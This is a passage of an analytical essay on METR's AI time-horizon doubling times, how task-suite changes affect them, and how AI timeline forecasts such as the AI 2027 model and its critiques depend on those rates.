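METR's data support doubling times from about three to six and a half months, and METR has published most of them. "Seven months" is for systems released since 2019, "four months" is for those released since 2023, and the figures near three months are only for those released since 2024 or 2025. The estimate also depends on the version of the task suite, because METR has changed the tasks since the original paper.

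### METR's figures by window and suite

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite, TH1, with TH1.1. METR dropped 15 of the 170 tasks, altered 53 and added 73, so 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged. It remeasured 14 of the 33 systems it had tested on TH1. The table gives the resulting doubling times in days, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Systems released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
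|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 (no interval) |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 (no interval) | 89 (no interval) |

The agreement in the first row means little because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. Both trends therefore start from the same three TH1 measurements, and the earliest points strongly influence the slope.

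METR described the change in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as progress being "20% more rapid". The doubling time fell by about 21%, but the growth rate rose by 26%, from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year. The 131-day estimate is just inside the TH1 interval. METR warns that this is a weak test, because the interval reflects how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

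The fastest figures have no uncertainty interval. Scaling the since-2023 interval to the shorter window using the standard-error rule for a fitted slope suggests a range of very roughly 70 to 120 days for the 89-day estimate.

METR updated the trend on 20 February 2026, when it added Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blog *AGI Progress Journal*, the doubling time fell to 183 days for the whole period and 123 days since 2023, with an interval of 100 to 149 days. The blog's own fits gave 100 days since 2024 and 45.5 days for the last six months. The last figure would mean horizons grow about 260-fold a year, which mainly shows that six months of data can't establish much about the trend.

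All these figures predate METR's March correction of the regularization mistake. If the correction lowered the newest horizon by 20% and left the oldest unchanged, the 131-day and 89-day figures would each lengthen by about five days.

The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is about 110 days. METR's latest version of the suite, TH2, includes much longer tasks, so this figure is not based on the same measurements as the January ones. The growth rate it implies is 79% faster than with a doubling time of 196 days, 19% faster than with 131 days, and 19% slower than with 89 days. Faisal quotes the figure without a measurement window, so readers can't tell which comparison is fair.

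### From five hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. A one-month horizon of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or 4.97 doublings. The next table gives the date when horizons would reach one month at each of METR's January rates.

| Doubling time | Suite and window | One-month horizon | Using the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | TH1, since 2019 | July 2028 | February to December 2028 |
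| 165 days | TH1, since 2023 | February 2028 | August 2027 to October 2028 |
| 131 days | TH1.1, since 2023 | September 2027 | May 2027 to February 2028 |
| 109 days | TH1, since 2024 | May 2027 | – |
| 89 days | TH1.1, since 2024 | February 2027 | – |

The first and last dates are about 17 months apart. Uncertainty about the starting level matters less. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the low end delays the date by four months, and starting from the high end brings it forward by five.

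The working week that Faisal reports a year later allows a rough check of these rates. By 20 November 2026, the 196-day rate would have produced a horizon of 19 hours, the 131-day rate 36 hours and the 89-day rate 90 hours. A working week, counted as 40 hours, is closest to the middle figure. It implies that the horizon has doubled every 124 days since Opus 4.5, or every 103 days if the newer model came out two months before the report. The comparison is loose because the suite changed, but only a large error could make either the slowest or the fastest rate fit.

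### How GPT-4 affects the trend

Three systems show why the suite matters so much. GPT-2 (February 2019) had a horizon of about two seconds. METR put the first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) at 5.4 minutes on TH1 and 3.5 minutes on TH1.1. It put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on TH1 and 320 minutes on TH1.1. The table gives the average doubling time between each pair.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 203 days | 222 days |
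| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 172 days | 151 days |
| Increase in growth rate | 18% | 47% |

Lowering GPT-4's horizon slows estimated growth before 2023 and speeds it up afterwards. More than half of the apparent acceleration on TH1.1 therefore comes from remeasuring the same systems on different tasks. The choice of tasks also affects whether METR's intervals for the doubling time overlap. The intervals since 2019 and since 2023 overlap heavily on TH1, but on TH1.1 the interval since 2023 ends at 161 days and the one since 2019 begins at 162.

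METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to the lack of rigid selection criteria. It still considers TH1.1 the better suite. The added tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, reducing the upper end from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or longer, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1.

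### Did growth really speed up in 2024?

*METR Time Horizons* points out that METR's original suggestion of a faster trend, with a doubling every three to five months, rested on only six systems. The post treats TH1.1 as confirmation of the faster trend and gives the current doubling time as about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. That figure is a compromise between four months for systems from 2024 and 2025 and three months for systems from 2025 alone.

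According to the post, the speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes. Developers used it to build reasoning models, and for a while they could increase it very quickly because it took up only a small part of their training compute. In the post's forecast, the doubling time returns to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning has become a large expense. Even a temporary speed-up has a lasting effect, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months. That lead equals two years of growth at the older pace.

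One commenter on the post saw signs that the slowdown had already begun, arguing that the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as reinforcement learning expanded, and returned to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50% horizons give this some support. They rose from 121 minutes for o3 to 320 for Opus 4.5, a doubling time of 158 days. But the doubling time is 113 days if measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came two months earlier and had a horizon of 60 minutes, so the slowdown depends on using o3 as the baseline. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months is also hard to reconcile with a full return to seven, unless its window reaches back far enough to mask the slowdown.

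A second possibility is that reasoning models produced a single jump and little change in the underlying rate. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper trend. A jump alone can distort a short fit. If horizons double overnight in the middle of a two-year window, the fitted line gains 0.75 doublings a year, enough to shorten a 196-day doubling time to 140 days. Shortening it to 89 days would take an eightfold jump. A jump in 2024 also cannot explain the growth between Opus 4.5 and the models of late 2026, since all of these models came after it.

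Correcting the scale for the flat stretch that Fithian found, where doublings come easily, would strengthen the case for a speed-up but date the speed-up later. Horizons crossed most of that stretch between GPT-4 and the end of 2024, so progress in 2023 and 2024 would look slower than it does on the plot. The growth of 2025 took place above 30 minutes and would look much the same.

The suite's limits are a more serious objection. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The dashboard also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. Evidence for the rate in 2026 therefore depends heavily on TH2's longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their November assessment that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

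### A check from another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not rely on METR's particular tasks, but it cannot give a doubling time. Its scale is linear, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 130 and GPT-5 scoring 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 300 would not mean twice the ability of 150. We can still compare how much the index's trend and METR's trend each steepened.

Epoch AI found that the index grew 90% faster from April 2024. The same speedup would shorten the doubling time of 203 to 222 days measured between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to 107 to 117 days. Epoch's estimate of a 40% acceleration in METR's own horizons would shorten it to 145 to 159 days. METR's 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within the first range, but the comparison assumes that a point on the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings, and nobody has shown that it does.

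The two measures are also not fully independent, because both lean towards programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests this may be why WeirdML was the only benchmark in its comparison that showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for such conditions.

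By late 2026 there was a claim of further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an earlier METR report from November on Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons had also grown twice as fast, a doubling time of 89 to 109 days would have fallen to 45 to 55. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months does not show this change. The horizon trend may average over a longer period, Anthropic may have moved faster than the field, or the index may exaggerate recent gains.

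The acceleration looks real for software tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of three and a half to four and a half months fits the evidence best. The 89-day estimate was probably too short. It came from the shortest window on the suite with the steepest trend, and horizons a year later seem to have been well below what it implied.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how hard it was to choose among these rates at the time. She predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If the horizon was five hours in November 2025, these figures imply the following doubling times.

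| Forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 254 days |
| Median | 24 hours | 178 days |
| 80th percentile | 40 hours | 134 days |

Cotra's 80th percentile implied slightly slower growth than the 131-day doubling time METR published as its central estimate later the same month, so she had given growth that fast about a one-in-five chance.

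After Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours in February, Cotra abandoned the forecast with ten months left to run. She relied less on that measurement than on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

This correction may have gone too far. If the frontier was at 40 hours in late November and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would end the year at about 52 hours, above her original 80th percentile but only half the revised guess. Growing from 12 hours in February to 40 in November implies a doubling time of 166 days, much slower than the trend. The simplest explanation is that the 12-hour measurement was too high. Replacing it with Barry's noise-adjusted figure of 7 hours 38 minutes gives a doubling time of 120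 days.

Cotra also doubts that horizons of several weeks mean much. People routinely divide a month-long software project among several workers, which they can seldom do with a one-hour debugging task. If AI systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, they might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A month of work for one person could be a fairly small step beyond a week on that measure, and the dates for a 167-hour horizon would then be less informative about what AI can do.

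### Software tasks and everything else

The faster rates apply to a narrow kind of work. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* quotes Thomas Kwa's guess that horizons on the benchmark would keep doubling every three to four months, while horizons on more realistic tasks would follow the older seven-month trend.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the METR chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated ones. The extrapolated figures are conversions from the Epoch index, not measurements, so part of the gap may be conversion error.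 But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and by almost three years if each takes seven.

METR's attempts to measure judgement have not yet produced a rate of improvement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

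### How people quote the chart

Some reports kept giving seven months as the current doubling time after METR had published shorter ones. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), published in April, describes the 170-task study but also gives horizons of about two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Those two systems came out less than ten months apart, so the figures imply a doubling every 3.7 months.

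Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI as a whole is "getting twice as good" every seven months. That figure is outdated, and it referred to the doubling of METR's time horizon, which was measured only on software-related tasks. A system with twice the time horizon is not twice as good in any general sense. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objected when the chart first appeared that the paper made no claim about tasks in general but that social media posts did. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that enthusiasts cite the chart as evidence that human-level AI is close, while others cite it as evidence of catastrophe.

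The news site Aigazine presents a difference between two measurement periods as a change over time. It says the doubling time "for capability" used to be seven months and has now compressed to around four, but the seven months come from the trend since 2019 and the four from the trend since 2023. METR's figure for the later period was 165 days, or 5.4 months, before the new suite reduced it to 4.3. More than half of the reported compression therefore comes from leaving out the years before 2023.

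The November 2026 reports that gave four months for the original plot made the opposite mistake. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to MIT Technology Review, so the error may have begun in the magazine or in the summary of its article. "Original" could also have meant the version of the plot just before the update, whose trend since 2023 had a doubling time of about four months. Either way, a reader who sees four months followed by 3.6 would conclude that the trend had hardly changed since METR first published it, although the growth rate had risen by about 80%.

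## Forecasts in which the doubling time shrinks

The forecasts in the last section use a fixed doubling time. Some timeline models instead assume superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks. The best-known example is the model behind AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In such models, the forecast date depends heavily on how fast the doubling time shrinks, and existing data provide little evidence of that rate.

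### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Suppose that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. The total time for all of them is:

S = 4.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.9² × 4.5 + …

Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Let S be the total time for infinitely many doublings. Multiplying S by 0.9 gives the same sum without its first term, so S − 0.9S = 4.5 and S = 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling.

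If the first doubling takes T and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d). When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings take a total of T / (1 − d), whatever the present level. With a constant doubling time, n doublings take n × T, which grows without limit as n increases.

The table compares the waits from a 15-minute horizon, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and a working year has 2,000 hours.

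| Target time horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months | 365 months |
| Unlimited | infinitely many | never | 45 months | never |

Raising the target horizon from 1.5 months to 1,200 years adds five years to the wait if the doubling time is constant, but only one year if it shrinks. The rate of shrinkage matters much more than the target. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. If each took 15% less, it would become infinite after 30 months.

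### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer.

Jurkovic and Lifland's simpler method, time horizon extension, starts from the 15-minute horizon that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an 80% success rate. It then counts the doublings needed to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put the required horizon at 1.5 months. Lifland put it at 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, partly because METR's tasks leave out many difficulties of real projects.

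The model draws the first doubling time from a distribution with a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the median by weighing METR's doubling times of 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024 against 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. METR had attributed the SWE-bench figure to mismeasured human times, so it was a poor reason to lower the median.

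Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling, and 10% to one that grows by 10%. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model also adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal systems are better than their released ones.

The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. Better algorithms account for half of all progress in the model, and AI assistance multiplies the pace of that half. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and reaches 5.5 in Jurkovic's central estimate, or 8.5 in Lifland's, when the superhuman coder arrives. At 8.5, with the other half of progress unchanged, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast as normal. The doubling time therefore shrinks in calendar time even in the simulations labelled "exponential". In the superexponential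 simulations, this speedup adds to the shrinkage already built in.

Lifland's inputs gave a median date of August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039. A more elaborate method, which Lifland trusted more, added separate estimates for skills that the benchmarks do not test and gave December 2028. In May 2025 Lifland moved the simpler method's median to February 2029, mostly because allowing for diminishing returns to research added 13 months.

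### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique, mostly of the simpler method. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and in detail later that year.

titotal's main objection was to the choice of curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason to prefer theirs. To show how much this matters, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal also objected that the original model treated the 10% as certain.

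The authors agreed that many different curves fit the data and that their reasoning had been underdeveloped. Lifland had already made the 10% figure uncertain in May, which moved the median by only a month. They also withdrew one of their arguments, that companies' shorter delays before releasing new systems were evidence of superexponential growth. As titotal noted, a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. But on reflection, they thought they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

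titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The superexponential curve also fitted the measured time horizons badly.

The authors traced much of this to a programming error. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the research multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the median by nine months and brought the multiplier for past years close to the authors' estimates. The superexponential curve then fitted the past horizons much better, which the authors attributed partly to luck because they had not tested it before publication. The exponential curve fitted worse than before, as expected with a 4.5-month doubling time when the long-run trend was seven months.

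titotal's third objection was that the present time horizon hardly affects the result. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder. The change adds 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take more than 13 years, but under the 10% rule they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

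The authors replied that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With that adjustment, if the starting horizon were ten times shorter, the first doubling would take 6.4 months instead of 4.5, and the ten-year horizon would arrive 19 months later. Without it, the delay would be only 2.4 months.

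This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. However, the model's 4.5 months came from measured trends, not from a theory that links doubling times to horizons. If METR had measured the growth rate correctly but overstated every horizon tenfold, the smaller delay of 2.4 months would be correct under the 10% rule. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and how fast it shrinks.

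The authors also accepted that a widely shared graph of the AI 2027 trajectory had not come from the model. Its caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, instead of 10%, and because of a coding error the curve did not follow that rule either.

Together, the May revisions and the later corrections moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. About 22 of the 27 months' delay came from the two changes to how the forecast models AI speeding up research. The 10% rule, which titotal had criticised most, stayed mostly unchanged.

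### Would a very capable AI have an unlimited time horizon?

The main argument given for superexponential growth is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa calls this a good argument in the January 2026 note for METR.

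titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, because taken literally it means completing a task that would take a person forever. The authors answered that a time horizon compares AI systems with people. An infinite one requires only that a system can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog was not persuaded that the trend must reach infinity in finite time, and called superexponential curves "unphysical".

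METR measures time horizons at a fixed success rate, so a system could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon if its own success rate fell below 50% on longer tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged this in a footnote to the original forecast. They later argued that a superintelligent system's success rate would more likely rise with task length or level off above the required rate, but they did not rule out a finite horizon.

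Even if the horizon becomes infinite, the argument does not establish when growth would start to accelerate. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point. The authors consider this possible but expect the acceleration to appear earlier.

They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 would mostly take better planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These few skills apply at every stage of a long project, so improving them should help with tasks of many lengths at once. titotal expected the opposite for language models, because far more worked examples exist for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long one usually needs someone with years of experience.

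Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a number. Under the 10% rule, the doubling from one month to two takes 37% less time than the doubling from one day to two. Nobody has shown that the difference is this large, or that it exists for AI systems.

### How much harder is each doubling?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the three fixed options with a continuous parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. This is the d in the formula above, applied to effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute as the previous one. Horizons grow superexponentially with effective compute when d is below 1, exponentially when it is 1, and more slowly when it is above 1.

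Lifland chose a median of 0.92, based mainly on intuition. He estimated the relative difficulty of doublings at different task lengths before calculating what any value would imply for the forecast. He expected doublings to become substantially easier only when tasks reached a length somewhere between weeks and months, so the formula shortens doubling times too fast at short horizons. He kept the formula because he found no equally simple one that matched his estimates better. He rejected 0.7 because it fitted past data poorly.

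The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kwa reports in the note for METR that changing d alone can move this date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on its value. With Kokotajlo's other settings, raising d to 1 delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Shortening the current doubling time to four months as well brought the date back to 2030, so an error in the current doubling time can cancel most of the effect of an error in d.

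The next table uses figures from late 2026. It starts from a one-week horizon at 50% success and a first doubling of 3.6 months, and assumes effective compute grows steadily, with no speed-up from AI research.

| Doubling difficulty factor | Wait for a ten-year horizon | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 months | 18 months |
| 0.9 | 22 months | 36 months |
| 0.92 | 24 months | 45 months |
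| 1 | 32 months | no limit |
| 1.1 | 49 months | no limit |

Forecasts with d = 0.9 and d = 1.1 differ by 27 months here, compared with almost 11 years from the 2025 starting point of 15 minutes. A forecast made now is less sensitive to d because fewer doublings remain, provided that the forecaster has chosen the right target.

### Can data determine the factor?

If the doubling time shrank steadily, the average doubling times from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 imply that each doubling took about 2.5% less time than the last on TH1 and about 5.7% less on TH1.1. If these rates continued, horizons would become infinite around 2043 on TH1 and around 2031 on TH1.1. Changing the task suite therefore moves the date by about 12 years, because a small difference in how quickly the doubling time shrinks makes a large difference to the date. This estimate is rough and uses only three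 systems.

The data also fit a different explanation, in which the doubling time dropped once, around 2024, and was otherwise constant. METR noted that its trend since 2019 became slightly less straight when it switched to TH1.1, which would happen under either explanation. Kokotajlo, who favours superexponential growth on theoretical grounds, leaned against reading the 2024 speed-up as evidence for it, because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time and the theory does not predict superexponential growth for them. He thought the expansion of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause.

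A more direct test is whether each doubling of task length adds less difficulty for AI as tasks get longer. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, doublings added unusually little difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, with no sign that the added difficulty keeps shrinking beyond 30 minutes. This is some evidence against applying a single factor below 1 at every length. But it does not contradict Lifland's view that the change comes at task lengths of weeks or months, because the longest TH1.1 task takes 30 hours.

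Longer tasks would help, but building them and timing people on them is expensive. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could already do most of its tasks. Kokotajlo had worried that METR might give up measuring horizons by 2027, which would leave no way to tell steady exponential growth from the start of a rapid acceleration. The longer tasks in TH2 reduce that risk for now.

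The deeper problem, according to Kwa, is that nobody has defined what a horizon of months or years would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects of that length involve working with other people. It is unclear whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. Equally reasonable ways of extending the suite could give different values of d.

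METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model by Kwa that does not use time horizons. The model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not allow superexponential growth in capabilities. It assumes that the share of AI research that AI can automate rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. A forecast can therefore give an early date without assuming that the doubling time for horizons shrinks, although Kwa's inputs are also mostly educated guesses.

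### S-shaped growth

An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, starts like an exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to level off.

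Ge and colleagues' result depends on how they measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak system and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% miss on a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total, while predicting twice GPT-4's five-minute horizon adds only 25. The newest few systems therefore largely determine the shape of the curve, and the earlier years of growth have little effect on it.

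The curve also conflicts with other measurements. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best systems of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so the ceiling would be roughly four hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, at about five hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons from the WeirdML coding benchmark, shows no levelling off after June 2025. Its horizons grew from 11.8 hours for o3-pro that month to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months, the same as the benchmark's average since 2023.

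The WeirdML figures do not support a shrinking doubling time either. Horizons doubled about every 3.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview and every 6.5 months from o1-preview to Opus 4.6. GPT-4's horizon is uncertain enough (4 to 51 minutes) to explain the apparent slowdown.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more plausible model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, growth continues only if developers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

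The two-sigmoid curve stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then falls below it. The working week that Faisal reports for November 2026 is about twice what the seven-month trend gives, so the predicted plateau had apparently not arrived by then. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the existing data could not rule out a plateau, and they did not present either curve as a firm forecast.

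Growth could also slow without any limit on the technology. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and research staff to slow as companies reach limits on chips, energy and investment. If effective compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long in calendar time, which could outweigh a factor of 0.92 for several years.

A coming plateau would be hard to detect early. On a sigmoid, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start, which is well within METR's published intervals. So if the current horizon is one working week, the trend could be heading for a ceiling of ten weeks and still look almost perfectly exponential.

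## How far published timelines move with the rate

If a forecast only extends a trend, its date moves in proportion to the doubling time. Published timeline models also include assumptions about the target, future compute and how much AI will speed up its own development, which can make the date more or less sensitive to the rate.

### The April 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the present doubling time of METR's time horizon in April 2026. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, and their median dates for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

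The forecasters changed other inputs along with the doubling time and did not publish a breakdown of the effects. A rough breakdown comes from shortening the time from the end of 2025 to each forecaster's predicted date in proportion to the doubling time.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 5.5 → 4 months | 5.5 → 4.5 months |
| Median for the Automated Coder | late 2029 → mid-2028 | early 2032 → mid-2030 |
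| Published shift | about 16 months | about 20 months |
| Shift from the rate alone | about 13 months | about 13 months |

Most of the rest of Kokotajlo's shift probably comes from a lower target. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which saves six months if each doubling takes four months. If each doubling is 8% easier than the last, as in Lifland's median case, the cut saves only about two and a half months.

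The project adopted the faster rate because METR had switched to TH1.1, newer systems had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters had looked more closely at the existing data.

The AI Futures Project's model can also respond more than proportionally to a change in doubling time. In the project's run with Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs and equally difficult doublings, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2034 to 2030. The wait fell from eight and a half years to about four and a half, whereas a proportional change would have reduced it to a little over six. This is probably because the model assumes that compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, and a faster trend reaches the target before much of that slowdown.

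Changes to the model's structure have moved the forecast more than any revision of the rate. With Lifland's median parameter estimates, the AI 2027 model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its successor predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller boost from AI research assistance, and about one each to slower growth in compute and staff, treating the compute used for experiments as an input to research, and revised parameter estimates, mostly those for time horizons.

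### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

In August 2026 the project added a method that depends less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at an AI company work with AI assistance.

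A speed-up of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the gain from AI is the speed-up minus 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady pace:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂((target speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present speed-up of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The gain (the speed-up minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time, counting from mid-August 2026.

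| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Target of 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

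The present speed-up matters more here than the rate. The gain from a 1.2x speed-up is five times the gain from a 1.04x speed-up, and the difference moves the date by a year. METR found a range of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of developers, but thought it too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate the help they get. Kokotajlo judged the speed-up to be 2x, between these estimates, drawing also on a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole.

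The target of 20x is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project's full model gives 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered it because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI inefficiently to finish a task. A reader of the project's blog questioned whether any speed-up could serve as the target, since AI that makes programmers many times faster may still achieve nothing without them. If people do the remaining work at their old speed, a 20x speed-up means that AI has taken over 95% of the work, and a company that dismissed its programmers would have nobody to do the other 5%.

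### Two survey answers and their doubling time

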